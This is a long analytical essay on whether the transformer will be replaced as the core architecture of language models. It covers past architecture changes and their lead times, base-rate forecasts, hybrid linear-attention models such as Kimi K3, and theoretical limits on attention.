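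The one forecast in Taylor's collection that was too pessimistic involved a different kind of error about form. In 2023 Taylor set language models the puzzle of finding a sequence of 20 words with exactly two places where a word appears twice in a row and two where a word appears three times in a row. Taylor expected that models might solve this exact puzzle by 2025 but would fail at something similar that people find easy. They didn't fail, and Taylor attributes the mistake largely to reasoning models. The core of those models was familiar, but Taylor hadn't foreseen how much a model would gain from reinforcement learning and long written reasoning. These are changes in the learning regime and in the use of the reasoning medium, and although both were small by the size test, they made a forecast about capability wrong.

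AI enthusiasts and sceptics both make overconfident forecasts. Carlini asked his readers for 30 forecasts each, as ranges that would contain the right answer 90% of the time. *AI forecasting retrospective* (Carlini, 2025) shows that on a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half could be right, whatever happened. He found the same pattern on every question, in both groups.

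The eight cases about form are too few to estimate how often such predictions are wrong. They are two markets on the transformer, the LessWrong prediction, the bet against Adam, and four calls from the State of AI Report. The two markets concern nearly the same fact, and only the LessWrong author and Gallagher predicted that something new would take over. None of the eight was about latent reasoning or how agents are organised. The wager between Rush and Frankle will add a ninth case on 1 January 2027, if they can agree on what "Transformer-like" means.

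## How long earlier changes of form took

There are few forecasts about the form of AI systems, but there is a longer history of changes in form, so another way to estimate the chance of a new change is to count the earlier ones. The table lists seven since 2012. A first convincing result is one that made competing groups take the design seriously, and a design is standard once most leading systems of its kind use it. The lead time is the time from the first convincing result to the design becoming standard.

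| Change | First paper | First convincing result | Standard | Lead time | Part of form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep convolutional networks for images | 1989 | October 2012 | 2013 | 1 year | Core |
| Recurrent networks for translation | 2013 | September 2014 | Late 2016 | 2 years | Core |
| Transformer | June 2017 | June 2017 | Early 2019 | Under 2 years | Core |
| Mixture of experts | 1991 | January 2017 | 2025 | 8 years | Core (a small change) |
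| Diffusion models for images | 2015 | June 2020 | Mid-2022 | 2 years | Core |
| Instruction tuning with human feedback | June 2017 | September 2020 | Early 2023 | 2½ years | Learning regime |
| Reasoning trained by reinforcement learning | March 2022 | September 2024 | Spring 2025 | 6–7 months | Learning regime, reasoning medium |

The median lead time is about two years from the first convincing result. Measured from the first paper, it is more than five, because some designs took a long time to produce such a result. Convolutional networks, which slide the same small filters over every part of an image, could read handwritten digits in 1989, but they did not win over the rest of the field until 2012. That year, a network called AlexNet got 15.3% of the images wrong in the ImageNet image-recognition contest, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Entropic Thoughts' *What Does an AI Revolution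 Look Like?* plots the contest entries by year and shows one or two using deep learning in 2012 and almost all using it in 2013.

Several of the dates are judgement calls. For human feedback, the table counts from an OpenAI model whose summaries people preferred to human-written ones. It could equally count from early 2022, which would make the lead time one year. That was when InstructGPT came out, and people preferred its smallest version to the original GPT-3, a model more than 100 times larger. The date for mixture of experts comes from Raschka, who describes a significant rise in its popularity in 2025. His evidence comes from open models, though, and companies that keep their designs secret may have switched earlier.

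### From recurrent networks to transformers

A recurrent network stores a summary of the text it has processed so far in a fixed-size vector. In 2014, researchers at Google used two of these networks to translate. The first compressed the source sentence into a vector, and the second generated the translation from it. On English-to-French translation, this method scored 34.8 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, compared with 33.3 for a conventional phrase-based system.

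A long sentence is hard to fit into one vector. In the same month, Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio published a version in which the second network had access to every source word and learned how much weight to give each. Beyer, in *Lecture 07 Intro Transformers*, traces the transformer to this learned alignment. So attention began as an addition to recurrent networks, and it was still one when Google moved its translation service to recurrent networks in late 2016.

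A few months later, another Google team removed the recurrence and kept the attention. Their transformer beat the best earlier English–German translation systems by more than two BLEU points after three and a half days of training on eight graphics processors. Aidan Gomez, one of the eight authors, says in Newcomer Pod's *Aidan Gomez Unfiltered on AGI, China & AI's Biggest Risk* (2026) that they built it for Google Translate and none of them had any idea what was coming.

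OpenAI used the transformer for GPT-1 in June 2018, Google for BERT that October, and OpenAI again for GPT-2 in February 2019. By then, nearly every major new language model was a transformer. Other fields took longer. Beyer describes a takeover of "one community at a time", and a convincing transformer for image recognition arrived only in October 2020. Even Google Translate adopted only part of the design at first. In 2020 it used a transformer to process the source sentence and a recurrent network to produce the translation, because the recurrent network was faster at that step.

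The transformer's advantage also depends on scale. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained transformers and LSTMs, the most common kind of recurrent network, with different amounts of computing power. They found evidence that transformers improve faster than LSTMs as compute grows. Many other innovations they tested showed little dependence on scale. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the transformer was worth between a 3-fold and a 46-fold increase in compute, and dependence on scale may be one reason the range is so wide. A comparison of the two designs using little compute in 2017 would probably have underrated the transformer.

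### From o1 to general adoption

Written reasoning developed much faster. In January 2022 Google researchers showed that large models solve more problems when the prompt contains examples with the steps written out. Two months later, a method called STaR fine-tuned a model on its own written reasoning that had led to right answers. OpenAI seems to have had a prototype of its reasoning model by November 2023, ten months before it released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a school mathematics contest, compared with 12% for its earlier model GPT-4o.

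DeepSeek previewed its own reasoning model ten weeks after o1, Alibaba followed within days, and Google did so in December. DeepSeek released the full model, R1, in January 2025, along with its weights and a description of the method. Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February, and Google released a new flagship that reasons by default in March. About half a year after o1, nearly every leading developer had a reasoning model.

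DeepSeek's method was simple enough to copy. The model writes a group of answers to the same problem, and a program marks each one 1 if right or 0 if wrong. Training then makes each answer more or less likely according to its score, which is its mark minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Earlier reinforcement learning for language models usually needed a second network to estimate how well an answer was going, but DeepSeek's method compares each answer with the rest of its group instead.

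Training of this kind, with no examples of reasoning to imitate, raised an experimental version of R1's score from 15.6% to 71.0% on the same AIME problems. Raschka notes that DeepSeek built R1 on an existing network, DeepSeek V3, which it had released only in December 2024.

### Why some changes spread in months and others in years

R1's quick development from V3 suggests one cause of the difference. A developer can add reasoning to a model it has already trained, see within weeks whether it works, and return to the old version if it doesn't. Replacing the core normally means repeating pretraining, which is by far the longest stage for a model like Olmo 3.

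But the need to retrain can't fully explain how long these changes took. AlexNet's designers and everyone who copied the idea trained their networks from scratch, yet the field switched within a year. Retraining was practical because AlexNet took less than a week to train on two graphics cards made for video games. Training with human feedback took two and a half years to become standard, even though developers could apply it to existing models. Until ChatGPT, few companies knew how much demand there was for a model that follows instructions.

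The other main cause is how well a design suits the available chips and software. Noam Shazeer co-wrote both the January 2017 paper that made mixture of experts work at large scale and the transformer paper five months later. Both designs came from Google and required training from scratch, but the transformer became standard about six years sooner. It processes text through large matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do very well. Mixture of experts saves arithmetic but not memory. DeepSeek V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, but all of them have to be held in memory, spread over many chips. If the network assigns too many tokens to a few experts, some chips fall behind while others wait. Developers had to learn to balance that load, and the saving matters most for very large models, which were rare before 2020.

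As Rush pointed out, chips built for the transformer make alternatives harder to try, and faster transformer code has the same effect. Gwern collected dozens of proposals for more efficient attention and concluded that, as of mid-2023, none had replaced the standard transformer in more than a few niches. One reason he gives is that engineers can optimise the standard version so well for the hardware. Earlier models from the French company Mistral restricted attention to a window of recent text, but Mistral Small 3.1 returned to regular attention. Raschka speculates that better-optimised code was the reason.

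Developers may also build a challenger's best ideas into the transformer instead of replacing it. Gomez, of Cohere, once expected state-space models to take over, but developers then found that they could add the useful parts to a transformer. "We still call it the Transformer", he told Newcomer Pod. This kind of borrowing makes it hard to date a change in the core architecture, and hybrid models may be such a change already under way.

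In Unsupervised Learning's *CEO of Cohere Aidan Gomez on Scaling Limits Emerging* (2025), Gomez, a co-author of the transformer paper, said that in 2018 he would have put the chance of people still using transformers seven years later at "pretty close to zero", according to TubeGraph. Llion Jones, another co-author, blames the transformer's success for the lack of a successor, arguing in VentureBeat's *Sakana AI's CTO says he's absolutely sick of transformers* that more people would be looking for something better if the current technology were worse.

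Scott Alexander thinks a successor to the transformer would spread faster today. In the Astral Codex Ten essay, he argues that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into scaling up, and that companies now have the computing power to scale a new design quickly. He seems right about the hardware. But he also says leading companies won't risk a new paradigm while scaling the current one still gets results. By his account, then, the delay would come from waiting for someone to take that risk.

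### From dates to a base rate

The simplest way to turn the dates into a probability is to assume that changes arrive independently and at a constant average rate. If k changes happened in the past T years, the next t years should bring kt/T of them on average. The chance of none is e raised to the power of minus that average, so the chance of at least one is

1 − exp(−kt/T)

In the 14 years from AlexNet to 2026, one neural core replaced another in the leading language systems once, when the transformer displaced recurrent networks. AlexNet doesn't count because it opens the period. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) explains that an event chosen as the start of a period is certain to fall within it, so it carries no information about the rate. With one replacement (k = 1) and a two-year horizon (t = 2), the formula gives 1 − exp(−2/14), or about a 13%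 chance of another replacement.

Six rows of the table follow AlexNet. Excluding mixture of experts, which left the rest of the transformer unchanged, there are five changes of any kind. The chance of at least one in two years is then 1 − exp(−10/14), or about 51%.

| What counts as a change since 2012 | Number | Chance within 2 years | Chance within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One neural core replacing another in language systems | 1 | 13% | 30% |
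| The above, plus the arrival of recurrent networks in translation | 2 | 25% | 51% |
| The above, plus diffusion models for images | 3 | 35% | 66% |
| The above, plus human feedback and trained reasoning | 5 | 51% | 83% |
| The above, plus mixture of experts | 6 | 58% | 88% |

A more detailed list of changes gives an even higher figure. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023), which counted how often large language models adopted particular innovations, credits 22 of those innovations to Google, OpenAI and Meta. Twenty-two changes in 14 years would give 96%, though the paper calls the choice of innovations "somewhat arbitrary".

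The starting estimate for the chance that the transformer will be replaced is 13%. The 51% figure is for a change about as big as human feedback or trained reasoning, which could happen without replacing the transformer, so it doesn't support the claim that the transformer will be replaced.

A rate estimated from one event is also very uncertain. The conventional 95% interval runs from almost zero to about one change every two and a half years, so the chance of a change within two years is between 0.4% and 55%. For five events, the range is 21% to 81%.

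Sevilla and Erdil allow for this uncertainty by averaging over possible rates. In their rule, the chance of no event in the next t years is (1 + t/T) to the power of −(S + 1), where S is the number of events in the past T years. One change in 14 years gives a 23% chance of another within two. The extra 1 is an imaginary additional event, added because the method breaks down without it when nothing has happened yet. They warn that this addition makes the forecast too high if there are good reasons to expect a long wait. Without the addition, the chance is 12.5%, close to the simple formula's result.

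Alexander bases his estimate on Lindy's Law rather than a count of past changes. By this rule of thumb, something that has lasted nine years has an even chance of lasting nine more. The nine-year-old transformer's chance of surviving another t years is then 9/(9 + t), so he gives a 25% chance of an equally revolutionary design within three years. Over two years it would be 18%. This is mathematically the same as Sevilla and Erdil's rule for a period of nine years with no events. Applied to the same period, the simple formula would give a chance of zero, which is absurd.

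The three methods give a 13% to 23% chance of a new core within two years. I trust the low end slightly more for adoption at the frontier because, at the median lead time, a design would need a convincing result about now to become standard by the end of 2028.

Gomez's 2018 expectation shows how badly a short record can mislead. Between 2012 and 2017, language systems changed their core architecture twice, first to recurrent networks and then to transformers. At that rate, the transformer had only about a 6% chance of lasting seven years. *Any changes to your median timeline until AGI*, a forum comment written about five years after the transformer appeared, similarly argues that the next shift was due because the transformer had come about five years after the deep-learning wave. It adds that another year or two without a shift would be a reason to expect a much longer wait. About four years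 have now passed since the comment without one.

### Are the intervals getting shorter?

Baciak, Cellucci and Falkowski (2026) argue in *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* that changes are coming faster and faster, so the next great shift may arrive sooner than past intervals suggest. As evidence, they state that GPT-3 and o1 were less than half as far apart as AlexNet and the transformer. Their own dates contradict this, since GPT-3 appeared in June 2020 and o1 in September 2024, a little over four years apart, while AlexNet and the transformer were a little under five years apart.

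Their longer history doesn't show steady acceleration either. It divides AI since 1943 into eras of 13, 30, 26 and 5 years, followed by the present era, which began with the transformer and has lasted more than nine years.

Baciak and colleagues have a better case that the intervals between changes are shrinking within the present era. Their milestones are the transformer, GPT-3, ChatGPT and o1, which are about 36, 29 and 22 months apart. But three intervals of random length would fall in decreasing order one time in six. It is also now 27 months since o1, so the intervals have already stopped shrinking unless something since then qualifies as a milestone. The pattern also depends on including ChatGPT, which they themselves describe as mainly an innovation in deployment. If it is replaced with InstructGPT, the first model of that line trained to follow instructions, the intervals become 36,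 19 and 32 months.

Their other example is the training that follows pretraining. They write that reinforcement learning from human feedback dominated for about 18 months, and a simpler method that learns directly from pairs of better and worse answers dominated for about 12. Variants of DeepSeek's group method, they write, now change within weeks. The first two periods are for whole methods, while the last is for variants of one method. By their own account, that method had dominated since 2024 and still did in 2026.

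Lists of milestones tend to show acceleration even where there is none, because people remember recent small changes and forget old ones. Alexander's list has nothing between 1967 and 2010, but Baciak and colleagues begin an era in 1986, with the revival of the algorithm that still trains neural networks. Other lists use different boundaries. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), Sutskever dates the age of scaling to between 2020 and 2025, with an age of research before and after it, and neither the transformer nor o1 marks a boundary in his account.

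Changes of form could still become more frequent. There are far more AI researchers than in 2012, and AI systems now do part of the research. But easy ideas run out, and the transformer's lead in software and investment keeps growing. Alexander expects the growth in researchers to at least cancel out the increasing difficulty. Too few changes of form have happened so far to show whether he is right.

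Individual models, by contrast, do come and go faster. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) tracked the use of 62 language models in scientific papers and found that each later year of release was associated with a 27% shorter time to peak use. Models from 2019 peaked after about four years, and those from 2023 after a year and a half. The analysis leaves out models whose use is still rising, which may exaggerate the trend somewhat, though the trend held when Trišović varied the minimum age of the models. The sample included only transformers, so a scientist who moved from one of these models to another every year or two since 2019 would have used the same core architecture throughout.

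## What released models are made of, 2019 to 2026

Anyone can easily check whether the core of open-weight models has stayed the same since 2019, because developers publish the weights and a configuration file that lists the layers. Raschka compared GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, with DeepSeek V3 and Meta's Llama 4, and found their designs surprisingly similar. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, differs more.

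| | GPT-2 (2019) | DeepSeek V3 (2024) | Kimi K3 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1.5 billion | 671 billion | 2.8 trillion |
| Weights used per token | All | 37 billion | 104 billion |
| Layers | 48 | 61 | 93 |
| Mixing between tokens | Full attention | Full attention with compressed keys and values | Linear attention in 69 layers, full attention in 24 |
| Position of a token | A learned vector for each position | Rotation of queries and keys | No explicit encoding |
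| Feed-forward step | One network | 9 of 257 experts | 16 of 896 experts, plus 2 that always run |
| Longest input in tokens | 1,024 | About 128,000 | About 1 million |

### The parts that stayed and the parts that changed

All three models are still stacks of layers, and each layer has a feed-forward step and a step that mixes information between tokens. Before K3 came out, Raschka concluded in *Recent Developments in LLM Architectures* that the basic recipe was still the original GPT's, with many parts upgraded or replaced.

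Position encoding has changed twice. GPT-2 added a learned vector to each token according to its position, and had vectors for only 1,024 positions. Most later models rotate the entries of each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. A query at position 10 turns by ten steps and a key at position 7 by seven, so their positions affect the dot product only through the three-step difference. K3 uses neither method. Its linear attention layers process the text in order, which probably gives the network enough information about word order.

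Many developers save memory with grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values. DeepSeek instead uses multi-head latent attention, which stores one short vector per token and reconstructs the keys and values of all the heads from it. Raschka reports that in DeepSeek's own tests, grouped-query attention made the model slightly worse and latent attention made it slightly better. Colleagues told him that latent attention is worthwhile only in large models. The Indian company Sarvam seems to have reached the same conclusion, since it used grouped-query attention in its model with 30 billion weights and latent attention in the one with 105 billion.

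In the feed-forward step, a small network called a router now picks a few experts for each token. The share of weights used for each token has fallen from 100% in GPT-2 to 5.5% in DeepSeek V3 and 3.7% in K3.

Developers have even changed how each step's output is added to its input. DeepSeek V4, released in April 2026, carries four parallel streams of vectors through the network and mixes them between layers. In K3, each layer can give different weights to the outputs of earlier layers. Raschka writes in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* that this improves results slightly and adds about 4% to the cost of training. This would count as a large change under a literal reading of the test used so far, because it makes one step in the standard description wrong. The modest benefit suggests that the test sometimes overstates the size of a change.

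### Attention to fewer tokens

The changes to attention matter more. Full attention takes a lot of compute on long inputs, and a reasoning model or an agent can easily accumulate hundreds of thousands of tokens. Gemma 3 limits most layers to a fixed window of recent text. DeepSeek V3.2 uses a more flexible method called sparse attention. A small indexer gives every earlier token a rough relevance score, and the attention layer then processes only the highest-scoring tokens, so a relevant sentence can be anywhere in the text. Because the indexer scores every earlier token, the work still grows with the square of the length, but each comparison takes much less compute.

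DeepSeek V4 also shortens the list of stored tokens. Some of its layers merge small groups of tokens into single entries and use only the most relevant entries. Others merge every 128 tokens into one entry and use all the entries, about 7,800 for a text of a million tokens. Both kinds of layer also keep the most recent tokens uncompressed. DeepSeek reports that, at a million tokens, the larger version of V4 needs 27% of V3.2's computation per token and 10% of its memory for earlier tokens.

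Merging loses detail, which may make answers worse, but outsiders can't tell by how much. Raschka points out that DeepSeek published no test that isolates the new attention. V4's good overall scores also reflect better data, a different optimiser and other changes.

### Linear attention

Sparse and compressed attention still store more as the text gets longer, whereas linear attention stores a summary of fixed size. Softmax is what prevents ordinary attention from doing this. It applies an exponential to every product of a query and a key, so the program needs all the earlier keys again for each new query. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI hardware, derives linear attention by removing softmax. The output for token t is then a sum of values, each multiplied by a plain dot product, and the terms can be regrouped:

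Σ vᵢ(kᵢᵀqₜ) = (Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ)qₜ

Here qₜ is the current query, and kᵢ and vᵢ are the key and value of token i, for every token up to t. The part in brackets on the right doesn't contain the query, so the network can build it up one token at a time. If S is that running summary, each token requires one update and one readout:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + vₜkₜᵀ

output = Sₜqₜ

The product vₜkₜᵀ is a grid of numbers with one row for each entry of the value and one column for each entry of the key. With the invented numbers for "the dog barked" from the first section, the three grids add up to

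| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Row 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Multiplying this grid by the query for "barked", (2, 0, 1, 0), gives (2, 6). The three dot products were 0, 4 and 2, and dividing (2, 6) by their total of 6 gives (0.33, 1.00). Softmax attention gave (0.33, 0.91), so the two methods nearly agree in this small example.

They agree less well over long texts, because the summary adds everything together. Suppose a program stores the number 3 under some key and later stores 5 under the same key. Reading with that key then returns 8, which is neither number. The delta rule fixes this by first reading what the summary already returns for the new key and then writing only the difference:

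Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + βₜ(vₜ − Sₜ₋₁kₜ)kₜᵀ

The network scales each key to length 1 and calculates βₜ, a number between 0 and 1, from the current token. When βₜ = 1, the new value replaces the old one and the example returns 5, while βₜ = 0.5 returns 4.

The delta rule removes old information only when a similar key comes up again. To clear out the rest, designers add a gate, αₜ, which shrinks the old summary at every step:

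Sₜ = αₜSₜ₋₁(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ) + βₜvₜkₜᵀ

I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. If α stays at 0.99, an entry loses half its strength in 69 tokens. This version is called Gated DeltaNet. K3 uses a refinement, Kimi Delta Attention, which gives each column of the summary its own α, so some columns can fade quickly while others last. Mamba-2, the best-known state-space design, has a gate too but no delta correction.

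Even with these additions, a small grid can't hold a long text exactly. K3's keys have 128 entries, so at most 128 of them can be at right angles to one another. When the grid stores more items than that, reading one also picks up traces of others. Much of the summary also fades quickly. *Systolic Linear Attention* (2026) estimates memory lengths in Kimi Linear, the small model in which Moonshot first tried the design. Half of the channels retain information for about one token or less, and only about 0.6% retain it for more than 8,000 tokens. Those few channels may be disproportionately important, but most of the grid seems to handle only nearby text.

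### The memory for a million tokens

In K3, a layer's fixed summaries take up only about 3.1 megabytes however long the text is, assuming each number takes two bytes. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* reports that the model has 96 attention heads, and *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* explains that each head's summary is a 128 by 128 grid. A layer's summaries therefore contain 96 × 128 × 128 numbers, or about 1.6 million.

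In a full attention layer with the same heads, each token adds a key and a value of 128 numbers each for every head. That is 24,576 numbers per token, or 49 gigabytes for a million tokens, more than 15,000 times as much as the summaries. For texts shorter than 64 tokens, the summaries would take more memory.

No developer would build a large model with 49 gigabytes of stored keys and values in every layer, so a realistic comparison has to include the memory savings that other models already use. The table assumes 93 layers in every row and, in the compressed rows, 512 numbers per token per layer, roughly as in DeepSeek V3.

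| Design of the 93 layers | Memory for one million tokens |
|---|---|
| Full attention, separate keys and values for all 96 heads | 4,571 GB |
| Full attention, 8 shared sets of keys and values | 381 GB |
| Full attention, compressed keys and values | 95 GB |
| 69 layers of linear attention, 24 of compressed full attention | 25 GB |
| Linear attention only | 0.3 GB |

Replacing three quarters of the layers therefore saves about three quarters of the memory, and nearly all of what remains is used by the 24 full attention layers. Compression had already saved much more while keeping attention in every layer. Replacing those 24 layers as well would save more memory, but developers keep some full attention layers because the running summary is worse for retrieving an exact item from earlier text, such as a name or a line of code.

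### Kimi K3 and the other hybrids

Moonshot tested its mixture of linear and full attention in October 2025, in a model with 48 billion weights. Nine months later it used the design in K3, which is almost 60 times as large. Every fourth layer of K3 has full attention, and so does the last layer. Raschka describes K3 as essentially a production version of the earlier model.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* states that K3 improves scaling efficiency about 2.5-fold over Kimi K2, its 2025 predecessor. K3's recipe should therefore need about 40% as much compute as K2's to reach the same quality. But the figure covers the whole recipe, including sparser experts, better data and new training methods, so nobody outside the company can say how much linear attention contributed. It may have contributed very little, since its main purpose is to reduce the compute needed for long inputs.

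K3 is a strong model, though Moonshot concedes that it trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects reported that, at its release, K3 ranked third on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis and second on an index from Vals AI, another tester. ITmedia's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に 「最高性能のオープンモデルはほぼ中国発」の理由* (2026), which summarises an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, reports that by September K3 was tenth on version 2 of the Vals index, which Claude Opus 5 led. Both the test and the competition had changed by then. On either ranking, a network with linear attention in most of its layers could compete with the leading models of its day.

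In November Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro, which keeps the 69 linear layers and replaces the full attention in the other 24 with DeepSeek's sparse attention. Each of those 24 layers attends to at most 2,048 earlier tokens, so no layer applies full attention to the entire text.

Several other developers have also released hybrids, with different proportions:

| Model | Developer | Release | Layers with a running summary | Layers with attention |
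|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0 H Small | IBM | October 2025 | 36 (Mamba-2) | 4 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | NVIDIA | December 2025 | 23 (Mamba-2) | 6 |
| Qwen3.5 | Alibaba | February 2026 | 3 in every 4 (Gated DeltaNet) | 1 in every 4 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | 69 (Kimi Delta Attention) | 24 |
| DeepSeek V4 | DeepSeek | April 2026 | None | All |
| MiniMax M2.5 | MiniMax | February 2026 | None | All |

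Granite and Nemotron go furthest in removing attention, but the two models listed are small, with roughly 30 billion weights each, and IBM and NVIDIA built them to be cheap to run. Qwen3.5 is better evidence that the approach works in a flagship model. Alibaba had first tried it in a side project, Qwen3-Next, while its main models kept full attention. Raschka (2026), in *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, takes its adoption in the main series as a sign that Alibaba was satisfied with the results. Developers have also begun to borrow each other's designs. For example, GLM-5.3-Flash, from the Chinese company Z.ai, uses Moonshot's form of linear attention.

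In the quarter of K3's release, linear attention appeared in 29% of the new models in the catalogue of hfviewer, a site that diagrams published models. A year earlier, it appeared in almost none. The catalogue gives obscure and famous models equal weight, so this share measures interest better than success. Hybrids aren't yet standard by the previous section's definition, since most new models still aren't hybrids.

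### Why MiniMax went back

MiniMax, a company in Shanghai, adopted linear attention before any of these developers and then abandoned it. Its large models of early and mid-2025 had seven layers of linear attention for each layer of full attention. In October 2025 it released M2, which used full attention in every layer. M2.5, released four months later, kept that design.

The team gave several reasons when it released M2. Its earlier hybrid model had matched full attention on standard benchmarks, but at larger scale it was clearly worse at multi-step reasoning. Finding such weaknesses in advance takes expensive experiments, because results from small models don't reliably carry over to large ones.

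The other reasons were practical. Linear attention does little arithmetic for each number it fetches from memory, so chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Its running summary is also more sensitive to rounding, which makes it harder to store in a compact format. The software also lacked good support for two common ways to save time: reusing stored work when many requests begin with the same text, and having a small model draft several tokens for the large model to check. The team still expected linear or sparse attention to become worthwhile as inputs grew longer.

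Some of these objections are weaker now. SGLang's *Kimi K3*, a guide to running the model with SGLang's open-source software, describes release-day support that included a shared pool of memory for the two kinds of layer. Moonshot also uses a more precise update rule than MiniMax did and keeps more full attention. K3's scores make it hard to argue that hybrids can't reason well at scale.

But Moonshot hasn't released a version of K3 with full attention in every layer, so better data and a much larger network could be hiding a weakness like the one MiniMax found. The next section discusses tests that compare such designs under equal conditions. MiniMax's M2.5 uses full attention, and developers still used it more than GLM-5 or Kimi K2.5 on OpenRouter, a service that gives them access to many models. Raschka attributes this partly to M2.5's small size and low price.

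### A new core or a cheaper transformer

Whether K3 has a new core depends on which of its layers one considers essential. By the size test used so far, the change is large, because most of its layers no longer compare tokens pair by pair. Those layers also bring back the recurrence that the transformer removed in 2017. They avoid the main drawback of older recurrent networks because their updates are simple enough for a chip to process a whole chunk of text at once during training. In 2018, most researchers would probably have called such a model a recurrent network with some attention layers.

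People who build and sell these systems tend to use the older name. NVIDIA (2026) lists K3's architecture type as "Transformer" on the page where it offers the model. There are good reasons to keep the name: the layers have the same position in the stack, the feed-forward step is the familiar one with experts, and training still begins with predicting the next token. More importantly, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5 came close to the frontier without linear attention, but so far no comparable model has done so without full or sparse attention. In April 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 52 on the index in Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), two points below the best open-weight models and eight below GPT-5.5.

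The core of some of the best open-weight models has changed a lot, but the change has mainly made long inputs more efficient to process, and there is no evidence yet that it gave these models an ability that full attention lacks. A forecast that something will "replace the transformer" remains wrong or undecided under most definitions, and hybrids like K3 complicate the wager between Rush and Frankle. If hybrids became standard and counted as a second replacement of the core since 2012, the simple base-rate estimate for another replacement within two years would rise from 13% to 25%.

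Hybrids may be a transitional stage, as recurrent networks with attention were before the transformer. Linear layers might replace attention entirely, but the earlier transition doesn't show which component will remain this time. The most recent step, from K3 to K3.1 Pro, made attention more efficient but kept the number of linear layers the same.

### What open models reveal about closed ones

All of this comes from models that anyone can download. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish the designs of their leading models, so outsiders can't check whether those models use linear attention, how many layers they have, or whether they are still transformers in the usual sense.

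Outsiders have little information about how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is built. Shortly before its release in September 2026, Kahn (2026) reported that part of the network used recurrent depth, also called a looped transformer. Such a network passes its vectors through the same layers more than once, which adds computation without adding weights. Raschka thinks the report is probably right but stresses that OpenAI hasn't confirmed it. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said only that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. That would fit either a loop with two passes or an ordinary stack with up to twice as many layers. Even two passes would be a small change, since each token would still go through a fixed sequence of attention and feed-forward steps.

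Open-weight models give indirect evidence about closed ones because they aren't far behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) looked up when a publicly available closed model had first reached each major open-weight model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The research group Epoch AI finds an average lag of four months since January 2026 on its own index, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates 4.4 months from the length of the tasks models can complete.

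Closed models lead by three or four months, so they probably don't owe that lead to a vastly better secret core. A developer with such a core should pull further ahead with each release, but the gap hasn't kept growing. Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it was released in July 2024, DeepSeek R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in November 2026. Lambert adds that Moonshot competes with far fewer resources than Anthropic or OpenAI, which makes a large hidden design advantage even less plausible.

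The lag measures what models can do, though, and two very different designs can get the same score. Open developers can also catch up by training on closed models' answers, which transfers ability without revealing anything about the network that produced them. Lambert believes this explains at most a small part of K3's performance. Raschka notes that companies may also have better models that they haven't released. A new core would presumably appear in those first.

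Published weights show a model's core exactly, but not how the weights got their values. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full account of the training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. A change in the learning regime could therefore go unnoticed even in a model that anyone can download.

The only well-documented case of a closed model changing form before open models did is OpenAI's o1, which open developers matched within months. But OpenAI had announced that o1 was a new kind of model, so competitors knew what to look for. A new core that greatly improved a closed model would probably be imitated about as quickly, or at least create a performance gap that outsiders could measure. A new core that only reduced the company's costs could go unnoticed for years, and linear attention may already be an example.

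## Mathematical limits of transformers and controlled tests of their rivals

Published weights can't show whether a new core architecture made a model better, because the data and training changed too. Two other kinds of evidence avoid this problem. Proofs can establish what a design can't do, however well it is trained. In matched comparisons, researchers train two designs on the same data with the same compute and tuning effort.

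### Why exact attention seems to need quadratic time

An algorithm might be able to produce the same output as standard attention without comparing every query with every key, since nobody has proved this impossible. But theorists have shown that such an algorithm would also solve an older problem much faster than any known method.

That problem is to decide, given two lists of n vectors of zeros and ones, whether some vector in the first list is orthogonal to some vector in the second. Two such vectors are orthogonal when their dot product is zero, which means they never have a 1 in the same position, as with (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, 0). Trying every pair takes about n² steps. Under the Orthogonal Vectors Hypothesis, for every δ > 0 there is a constant c such that no algorithm solves the problem in n²⁻ᵟ steps when the vectors have c log n entries.

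*Softmax Attention with Any Temperature in Fixed Dimension* (Huang and Chen, 2026) gives a short method for finding the highest dot products with attention, which can be used to detect orthogonal pairs between two lists of vectors. The first list provides the queries, and the second list, with the sign of every entry reversed, provides both the keys and the values. An orthogonal pair then scores 0 and every other pair scores −1 or less, so the highest score for each query shows whether it has an orthogonal match in the second list.

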